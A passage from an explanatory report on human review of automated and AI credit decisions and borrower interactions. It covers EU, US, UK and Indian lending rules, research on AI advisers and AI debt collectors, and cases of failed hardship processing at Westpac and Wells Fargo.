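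The lender may make the loan only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations, so a sympathetic reviewer still needs evidence. Article 18 also bars lenders from using the GDPR's special categories of data, which include health data, in the assessment. This is a problem for someone like the technician, whose missed card payments are best explained by her surgery. She is entitled to give her point of view, but the lender apparently can't count a hospital letter in her favor. A letter from her employer confirming four months of unpaid leave, without the reason, would be safer.

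Article 18 also limits what a person on the loop can do about wrong approvals. Once the lender has signed the contract, it can't cancel the loan or worsen its terms because it assessed the borrower incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. An auditor who finds such an error in a weekly sample can fix the software but can't reverse the approval.

The article sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require a different employee to do it. It also doesn't specify how much time or authority the reviewer needs. An employee who reruns the same software and confirms the result would hardly provide human intervention, but regulators and courts will have to decide how much more the employee must do.

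These rights are very new. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by November 20, 2025 and apply it from November 20, 2026, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody, which noted that Ireland had not yet published its legislation when it wrote. A delay matters because an applicant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private lender. Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Tratamiento automatizado de datos en la concesión de crédito*, argues that the directive can't protect borrowers from automated decisions without the GDPR and the EU's AI Act to complement it.

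### Mortgages are outside it

The new directive excludes mortgages and other loans for buying property because the Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014 already covers them. Under the 2014 directive, a lender must assess an applicant's creditworthiness thoroughly. If it refuses the loan, it must tell the applicant without delay and say whether it based the decision on automated processing, but the directive doesn't require it to offer a review.

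An applicant in the EU who is refused €150 of "buy now, pay later" credit can therefore ask for a human review even if an employee took part in the decision, but one who is refused a €230,000 mortgage has to rely on Article 22, which may not apply if an underwriter signed the refusal. National legislators can close this gap because the new directive lets them adopt similar rules for loans outside its scope.

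### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classifies AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except for AI that detects financial fraud. Article 14 requires the companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Someone assigned to the task must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
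- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case;
- stop the system safely.

The lender must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement comes closer than the other rules to what research suggests a reviewer needs. The Act doesn't require those people to approve each loan, though it does require two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems. A lender can comply with a person on the loop, provided that person can actually override a decision or stop the system.

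An AI that only reads bank statements for an underwriter is a harder case. The Act exempts some tools that perform preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, and a tool that works out an applicant's debts and income from her transactions may well be profiling her.

Lenders don't have to follow these rules yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026. National Law Review reports that the digital omnibus, an EU law amending the Act, took effect on July 27 and delayed the start to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive still apply.

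### The US duty to give reasons

US federal law entitles a refused credit applicant to reasons for the decision, but not to a review by a person. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The duty is the same whether software or an underwriter made the decision.

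The lender can't simply tell a rejected applicant that she failed to reach the required score. If a scoring system rejected her, the reasons the lender gives must be factors the system actually scored, even if she would find them puzzling. The regulation's official commentary uses the age of a car as an example. If a person rejected her, the reasons must be facts that the person actually considered. An underwriter who signs off on the software's refusal and then picks a plausible reason from a list could therefore break the rule, even with good intentions.

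Complex models make it harder to comply. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* notes that even a model's provider may struggle to interpret how many variables interact. It also reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B in July 2026. Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims about mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws.

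A truthful reason can also be too vague to expose a mistake. The technician's notice might list "excessive obligations in relation to income", a standard phrase on Regulation B's sample form. She wouldn't learn that the software had counted an extra $300 a month in obligations. Federal law lets her dispute errors in her credit report, but this mistake is in the lender's reading of her bank statements. She can ask the lender to reconsider her application, but Regulation B doesn't require it to.

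The US rule closest to requiring a person in the loop is the FHA's ban on accepting or denying a loan based solely on the TOTAL scorecard's assessment. The rule applies to loans the FHA insures, so it doesn't cover the conforming loan the technician would probably want.

### Could an AI be a loan officer?

The rule that a loan originator must be an "individual" comes from the SAFE Act, which Congress passed in 2008 during the mortgage crisis. It covers people who take mortgage applications and offer or negotiate loan terms for pay. Those who need a state license must provide fingerprints, complete at least 20 hours of courses and pass a test. Bank employees must register and provide fingerprints but don't have to take the test.

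An AI agent can't do any of this, except perhaps pass the test. Suppose an agent talks to the technician, takes her application and offers her a rate of 6.5 percent. If a licensed officer supervises the conversation and takes responsibility for the offer, the lender can argue that the agent is just the officer's tool. If no officer is involved, the lender might argue that no individual has done anything that needs a license, but a state regulator could reply that the lender is using software to avoid the law. Congress didn't have such agents in mind in 2008, so the law's wording doesn't settle the matter.

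Even a strict reading of the SAFE Act would protect borrowers less than it seems to, because the license covers the person who deals with the borrower and discusses terms. An underwriter employed by the lender usually doesn't need a license if they do neither. The Act could therefore keep a person in the conversation while software makes the credit decision.

### What Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require

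A lender that breaks the two companies' AI rules may lose the ability to sell its loans. The rules also cover nonbank lenders, which the bank regulators' guidance on models does not.

Freddie Mac acted before Fannie Mae, announcing a governance framework for AI and machine learning in *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025), effective March 3, 2026. Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers* compares the two companies' rules and describes Freddie Mac's as an operational checklist. Freddie Mac requires lenders to assess their systems for specific kinds of attack, monitor them for bias and declining performance, and have internal and external auditors examine them. Lenders must also separate duties to prevent conflicts of interest and get senior managers to approve their AI policies.

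Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a two-page letter to lenders dated April 8, took effect on August 6. It requires a lender to have written policies on how it develops, uses and maintains AI, and an owner who reviews those policies at least once a year. The lender must hold its vendors to standards that are no less protective. If Fannie Mae asks, the lender must promptly disclose which types of AI it uses, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Fannie Mae's *Servicing Policy Communications* shows that the company updated the letter on October 21.

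The April letter doesn't require a person to approve, review or even sample individual loans. The Freddie Mac duties that Cooley lists concern the lender's organization and its systems as a whole, so a lender could have excellent policies, audits and reporting lines without anyone opening the technician's bank statements. Freddie Mac's rules do require someone to monitor the system, which is at least a weak form of human-on-the-loop oversight.

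Joe Sorbello, a product manager at a vendor, suggests in National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance* that the rules will help lenders decide where automation ends and the human in the loop takes over. The rules may prompt lenders to consider the question, but they leave the decision to the lender. Freddie Mac's requirement that lenders cover any losses it suffers from their use of AI may influence that decision more, because it gives a lender that worries about misread documents a good reason to pay somebody to check them. Fannie Mae's letter contains no such clause, but a lender that sells to both companies has to satisfy the stricter rules of each. National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* (2026) notes that Fannie Mae's rules also apply to AI that subcontractors use.

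### State laws

Some US states have gone further, but their laws often exempt lenders. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, lets people question the result of automated profiling, learn the reason for it and have a company reevaluate a decision based on incorrect data, such as a misread bank statement. But the law exempts banks, as well as data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. That data includes most of what people put in a loan application.

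California's privacy regulations have a similar gap, but they do define human involvement, and businesses must apply that definition from January 1, 2027. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyzes it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets that standard, the business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. A lender that isn't covered could still use the definition to assess its own reviewers.

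Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully but doesn't require a human reviewer. Colorado legislators went further in 2024 by passing an AI act that covered lending and promised people an appeal with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 they postponed its start date and came under strong pressure to narrow it. A lender should check the act's current text and start date before building an appeals process around it.

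### The United Kingdom and India

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened the rule on automated decisions in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, companies have generally been free to make significant decisions, including mortgage decisions, by software alone, unless the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The change is smaller for loan applicants, because lenders could already automate decisions that were necessary for a contract. The Act also defines a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", a test that European regulators had set out only in guidelines.

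The Reserve Bank of India relies more on complaints. Its 2025 digital lending rules require lenders to appoint an officer to handle borrowers' complaints, and forbid them to raise a credit limit automatically unless the borrower has asked. Its fair-practice rules require banks to give written reasons for refusing a loan. None of these rules requires an employee to take part in each decision. In August 2025, a committee appointed by the Reserve Bank recommended that AI in finance should defer to human judgment, but its recommendations are not binding.

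### Is a right to human review worth having?

One argument for such a right is that some mistakes are likely to be noticed only by the applicant. The technician knows that her $300 payment happened just once, but nobody at the lender does. People who ask for a review should also have better explanations, on average, than those who don't. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should be able to challenge important automated decisions, as they can challenge many decisions by officials.

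Reviews can also pay for themselves. If an applicant with a good explanation earns the lender $1,600 on average and a review costs $60, the lender covers its costs when one review in 26 finds such an applicant, provided the reviewer doesn't approve people she should have refused. Each reversal also lets the lender see whether someone its software refused repays.

The main argument against the right is that human decisions aren't necessarily better. Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better. The evidence from lending gives this some support. Software did better than car loan underwriters, and people who estimated default risk with a model's help did worse than the model alone. Review by someone who judges applications less well than the software would delay the outcome for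 a refused applicant and bring little benefit.

A right that applicants must invoke themselves also favors those who know about it, have time and write well. If confident applicants ask for reviews more often, the right could widen the gaps between groups. It doesn't correct a biased model, because most people the model wrongly refuses will never complain.

Cost is a serious objection for small loans. If the lender gains only $160 from finding a good applicant, more than one review in three has to find one to cover the $60 that each review costs. A lender might respond by raising its prices, dropping its smallest loans, or making the reviews a formality. By this measure, the EU's broadest right covers the wrong loans. It applies to small consumer loans, where a review is hardest to justify financially, but not to mortgages, where a wrong refusal can deprive someone of a home and the lender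 could easily afford another hour of work.

Much of this disagreement is about what the reviewer does. If she reweighs the same numbers, Huq's side has the better argument. If she asks the applicant what is wrong or missing, checks the answer against documents and reruns the corrected file, she is doing what people have done best in the lending experiments, while the software still weighs the numbers. Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive seems to allow such a review, since it gives the applicant a hearing as well as a second decision. A right limited to correcting facts would be cheaper and easier to defend than a right to have a person decide. The lender would still have to check separately for bias in the whole model.

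| Rule | What triggers it | What the person must be able to do | Before or after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision by software alone, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Hear the applicant and reconsider | After, if the applicant asks |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 (from November 20, 2026; not mortgages) | Any automated processing in the credit assessment | Explain, hear the applicant and review the decision | Usually after, if the applicant asks |
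| EU Mortgage Credit Directive | Refusal of a mortgage | Nothing; the lender must disclose automated processing | After |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2, 2027) | Use of AI to assess creditworthiness | Understand, override and stop the system | During use; no approval of each loan |
| US Regulation B | Refusal by software or a person | Nothing; the lender must give specific reasons | After |
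| US SAFE Act | Taking a mortgage application and offering or negotiating terms for pay | Hold a license or registration | Before, but not for the credit decision |
| Freddie Mac's AI rules (from March 3, 2026) | Use of AI on loans sold to or serviced for the company | Monitor and audit systems, and approve policies | During use; no approval of each loan |
| Fannie Mae's AI rules (from August 6, 2026) | Use of AI on loans sold to or serviced for the company | Maintain policies and review them every year | During use; no approval of each loan |
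| California's privacy regulations (from January 1, 2027; most loan data exempt) | A significant decision without real human involvement | Overturn the decision, if the business offers appeals instead of an opt-out | After, if the applicant appeals |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Hear the applicant and reconsider | After, if the applicant asks |
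| Reserve Bank of India's digital lending rules | A borrower's complaint | Handle the complaint | After |

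## When do borrowers need to deal with a person?

The hospital technician may deal with her lender for thirty years, but approving her mortgage takes only a few weeks. Before the decision, she has to choose a loan and explain her missed card payments. Afterward, she may need to dispute an error or ask for help when she can't pay. AI agents now take part in many of these conversations and can answer most routine questions, but they cause more trouble when a borrower's problem is unusual or the lender's records are wrong.

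### Choosing a loan

Borrowers seem happy to let AI help them shop for a loan. *Nearly half of Americans comfortable with AI mortgage decisions* (Once, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 1,000 US consumers. About 77 percent were comfortable with AI comparing rates and loan options, and 65 percent with AI determining whether they qualify, but only 49.2 percent with AI approving or denying the application. If an unexpected problem threatened the closing, 54.4 percent would turn to a human loan officer, 28.4 percent wanted a person and AI together, and 7 percent wanted AI alone.

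The mortgage lender Lower, which sells its own AI product, commissioned the survey. Among people who had already used AI for a loan question, 72.1 percent were comfortable with AI decisions, compared with 41.1 percent of the rest. Lower interprets this to mean that people trust AI once it has worked for them, but people who already trusted AI were probably also more likely to try it. The question also combined approvals and denials, and many people might welcome an approval from AI but want a person to explain a denial.

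Agents make it easier to get a loan, but a loan that is easy to get may still be a bad choice. PYMNTS reports that a portal from the vendor Tavant lets a homeowner move from paying her mortgage to exploring a refinance in one click, and that refinance applications now take a third less time. Suppose a new loan would cost the technician $5,000 in fees and save her $90 a month. She would need 56 months to recover the fees, so if she moved after three years she would lose $1,760. An agent can do this arithmetic only if it asks how long she plans to stay, which a loan officer who earns a commission may also fail to do.

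People also respond differently to the same offer when they know a machine is making it. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did. When the AI disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI, its success rate fell by 80 percent.

The best evidence on advice comes from one of Germany's largest savings banks. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested advice about whether to invest in other people's personal loans. The study's AI predicted defaults from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the loan's purpose. Twenty-seven bankers saw the same facts and the AI's risk rating, then made the final recommendation. They agreed with the AI on 70 percent of loans, and their recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate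 than the AI's. That difference could easily be chance, but with so few bankers, the true drop in accuracy could be as large as about 8 points.

The researchers then gave 130 customers €100 to invest in each of ten loans, with a chance of keeping the proceeds of one decision. Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow advice from a banker working with AI than advice from AI alone. They also earned about 45 percent more, because the advice was usually right. The effect was clearest for the riskier loans.

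Customers didn't seem to think the banker had improved the advice. They followed it about as often when told it came from a banker, with no mention of AI. A follow-up online experiment with 100 people pointed to emotional trust in the adviser as the reason people followed the advice. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust would lead customers to follow bad advice if the AI were unreliable.

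The bankers' half of the experiment resembles underwriting because they judged whether borrowers would default. It adds to the evidence that people rarely do better than the software when they see only the data it has. The customers' half is less relevant to mortgages because the customers were investing the researchers' money and the bankers earned €10 for a correct recommendation, whereas a loan officer usually gains when the customer borrows. If a person's involvement makes advice more persuasive, a lender could use an officer's name to sell an AI's recommendation that the officer has barely read.

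### Disclosing something awkward

Other borrowers miss payments for reasons that are more embarrassing to explain than the technician's, such as a gambling problem, a divorce or a violent partner. Some of them may find it easier to tell a machine. Choi and colleagues cite several studies in which people minded less when a machine, rather than a person, observed them doing something wrong. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people answer health questions from an animated interviewer. Those who believed software controlled it were less afraid to disclose personal information than those who believed a person did.

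Neither finding comes from loan applications, where the borrower knows the lender may use her answers against her. In the Lower survey, 54.3 percent were comfortable with AI reviewing their financial documents, fewer than would let it decide whether they qualified. Some people may therefore see a machine as less private than a loan officer, perhaps because it records everything.

A borrower may also prefer a machine because she expects an officer to be prejudiced. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied US government-backed pandemic loans to small businesses. Black-owned businesses got these loans mainly from highly automated lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. Traditional banks lent more to Black-owned businesses after automating their loan processing. The banks bore no credit risk on these loans, so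 the result may not apply to mortgages. AI can also be biased, and language models have recommended worse terms for applicants with typically Black names.

A person can help with the consequences of a disclosure. If a borrower reveals that her husband is violent, someone may need to stop sending letters to their shared address and speak to her separately about a joint loan. An AI agent can recognize the problem, but a lender may have good reason not to let it make these changes alone, because an impostor could tell the same story to gain control of the account.

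### Disputing an error

Suppose the technician's lender still lists the one-time $300 housing payment as a monthly debt. She asks a chatbot why her debt ratio is 43 percent, and it answers that her monthly debts include a $300 housing payment. The answer matches the lender's record, but she disputes that the record is correct.

Borrowers have complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) about this kind of exchange. The CFPB's 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance* describes chatbots that failed to recognize a dispute unless the customer used particular words, or that just repeated the disputed information. One person who received a collection notice for a debt he said he didn't owe was repeatedly told by the company's chat to log in, but he had no account. Another borrower spent two weeks trying to reach a person at a company that had apparently frozen her credit report.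 The company's chatbot said the report was not frozen, but her mortgage company couldn't open it and her refinance stalled.

These complaints don't show how common such failures are. About 98 million people used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and those who got a quick answer had no reason to complain to a regulator. Many of those chatbots also relied on menus and keywords. Current agents interpret ordinary speech far better, so they should recognize more disputes.

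A borrower with a dispute needs someone who can understand the complaint, check the bank statement and correct the record. The first person to answer the phone often lacks the authority to do this. Such a person is little better than the chatbot, and the CFPB criticized highly scripted employees for being inflexible in the same way.

### Falling behind on payments

A borrower who can't pay usually deals with a servicer, the company that collects payments and handles the account for the loan's owner. Fannie Mae's *Outbound Contact Attempt Requirements* (2018) required servicers to start trying to reach the borrower by the 36th day of delinquency and to keep trying every seven days. Fannie Mae's *Achieving Quality Right Party Contact with a Borrower* (2018) listed what the servicer should find out: why she stopped paying, whether the cause is temporary or permanent, whether anyone lives in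 the home and whether she can repay the debt. The servicer must also explain her options.

Those options depend on how far behind she is, whether she can catch up and whether she wants to stay in the home, according to FHLBank Des Moines' *Mortgage Default Toolbox*. Suppose the technician borrowed $234,000 for 30 years at 6.5 percent and pays $1,900 a month, of which about $1,480 goes to the loan and $420 to taxes and insurance. Five years into the loan, she needs a second operation and misses four payments, or $7,600 in total. The table shows how her options vary with what she tells the servicer.

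| What the servicer learns | Likely option | What it could mean for her |
|---|---|---|
| She is back at work on $6,000 a month | Repayment plan | She pays $2,533 a month for a year, then $1,900 again |
| She will be back in two months | Forbearance, a temporary pause or reduction in payments | She owes $11,400 in missed payments by the time she returns |
| She is back, but will earn only $4,500 a month from now on | Modification, a change to the loan's terms | She pays about $1,590 a month, including the $420 for taxes and insurance, if the servicer adds the missed payments to the loan, spreads the balance over 40 years and cuts the rate to 5.5 percent |
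| She can't return to work, and the home is worth more than she owes | Ordinary sale | She repays the loan and keeps what is left |
| She can't return to work, and the home is worth less than she owes | Short sale, or giving the home to the lender | The lender accepts less than the full debt, or takes the home without a foreclosure |

The payment history is the same in every row. A model could estimate which row is most likely, but the technician knows which one applies, or at least what her doctor and employer have told her. If the servicer guessed wrong and put her on the repayment plan when her pay had permanently fallen to $4,500, the plan would take 56 percent of her income and she would probably default again.

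These facts tend to come out in conversation because the borrower doesn't know which ones matter. She may say that she is "back at work" without mentioning that she now works fewer hours. The servicer has to ask about her next paycheck and then whether her hours will increase. The borrower may also have stopped opening letters, or may promise whatever will end the call fastest.

An AI agent can ask the same questions, and servicers are starting to use agents on the phone. Lee (2026) reports in *Carrington's $200B in servicing goes AI-native with Kastle deal* that Carrington's contact centers will use AI agents both to work alone and to assist employees. Lee (2026) also reports in *PennyMac jumps on voice agents with Amazon partnership* that PennyMac has adopted voice agents in a partnership with Amazon. Federal servicing rules that took effect in 2014 required all but small servicers to assign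 employees to a borrower by the 45th day of delinquency and make them available by phone. A servicer that wants an agent to do that job should check the current rules first.

### AI debt collectors

The strongest evidence on AI in debt collection calls comes from a Chinese company that makes small consumer loans without collateral. Its AI callers could understand speech, answer questions and ask for a promise to pay. The company left almost all overdue debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the AI permanently and passed larger ones to people within six days. Choi and colleagues compared debts just above and just below 300 yuan. After a month, the company had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount on debts left to the AI than on those passed to people. After a year, the gap was about 5 points.

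The company also ran a randomized experiment with larger debts. AI called half of the borrowers for the first five days before people took over, and people called the other half throughout. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 points less than the human callers. People then closed most of the gap, but 0.8 points remained on day 30 and barely shrank over the next 11 months. The borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments. A first call from an inexperienced person did not cause similar lasting harm.

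Promises to pay may explain part of the difference. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a person, and they broke more of the promises they made to it. The AI's calls were 31 seconds shorter on average. Even after counting human callers' salaries, the AI was no more cost-effective than people for the smallest debts, and it was less cost-effective for larger ones.

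This AI dates from around 2021, and a current voice agent might do much better. The experiment also measured how much the company collected, not whether the outcome was good for the borrower. Human callers sometimes suggested asking relatives for money. If the technician is too embarrassed to tell a person that she can't afford $2,533 a month, she may promise to pay it and default later. She might tell a machine the truth, which would help a servicer assess her hardship more than a promise would.

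Software has done better at deciding whom to call. *Artificial Intelligence and Debt Collection* (Zhou and Wang, 2024) reports a randomized experiment in the Netherlands in which an algorithm's choices led to more repayment with fewer calls than collection officers' choices did. The algorithm based its predictions on collectors' notes about borrowers, so it depended on someone having talked to the borrowers and recorded what they said.

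### Lost applications and wrong calculations

The worst documented failures in hardship cases involve ordinary automation, and people could have stopped them much sooner. Australian law generally gives a lender 21 days to answer a borrower who says she can't pay. From October 2015, customers of the bank Westpac could apply for help through an online form. Several automated systems were supposed to pass each form along to the team that made the decisions.

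According to the judgment in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2026), network failures, a badly configured file transfer and formatting errors stopped some application forms from arriving. A report listed missing applications, but staff didn't raise them with the right teams. In all, Westpac failed to process at least 1,013 applications properly, and it answered 277 of them late or not at all. The applicants included people with serious illnesses and victims of family violence. Westpac recorded defaults on some customers' credit files and sold some of their debts to collectors.

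Sixteen customers complained to Westpac between 2017 and January 2022, but the bank did not investigate properly. It identified the first fault only after another customer phoned to ask about her application. In May 2026, the court ordered Westpac to pay A$26 million and called its conduct grossly negligent. In a similar case, ASIC's *NAB and AFSH penalised $15.5 million for failing customers facing financial hardship* (2025) reports that National Australia Bank and a subsidiary failed to answer 345 applications on time.

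Westpac (2023) said it received about 630,000 hardship applications over roughly the same period, so it left only about one in 2,300 unanswered or answered late. An auditor who sampled the decision team's files would not have found the problem, because the missing applications weren't among them. She would have had to start from the forms customers submitted and check that each one had reached the team.

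A software error at Wells Fargo overstated the attorneys' fees of homeowners facing foreclosure, so the bank refused them loan modifications or repayment plans for which they qualified. Fortune (2018) reports that the bank counted 870 wrong refusals between 2010 and 2018, about 545 of which ended in foreclosure. The CFPB later concluded that the bank had wrongly denied thousands of modifications over at least seven years.

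The bank learned of the fee error in 2013 and tried to correct it, but discovered in March 2018 that it hadn't succeeded, according to GlobeSt (2022). A reviewer who reran the calculation for a refused homeowner would have got the same wrong answer. She could have found the error by comparing the fees in the calculation with the attorney's bill.

AI agents add another risk because they can give a borrower false information in a confident, friendly voice. If an agent tells the technician that her application is complete when a pay stub is missing, she may miss the deadline and lose her chance of a modification. She has little reason to expect a regulator to find the error. By July 2026 the CFPB had issued no consent orders against servicers that year and was cutting its enforcement staff by 80 percent, according to *Your AI Vendor Can Be Wrong, Regulators Will Still Look at You* (Barilone,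 2026).

The technician then needs someone who can read the record of her conversation, reopen the application and postpone a foreclosure sale while the servicer checks what happened. An AI agent could safely start the postponement on its own at midnight, because a delay of a few days costs the servicer little, but a completed sale may be impossible to undo.
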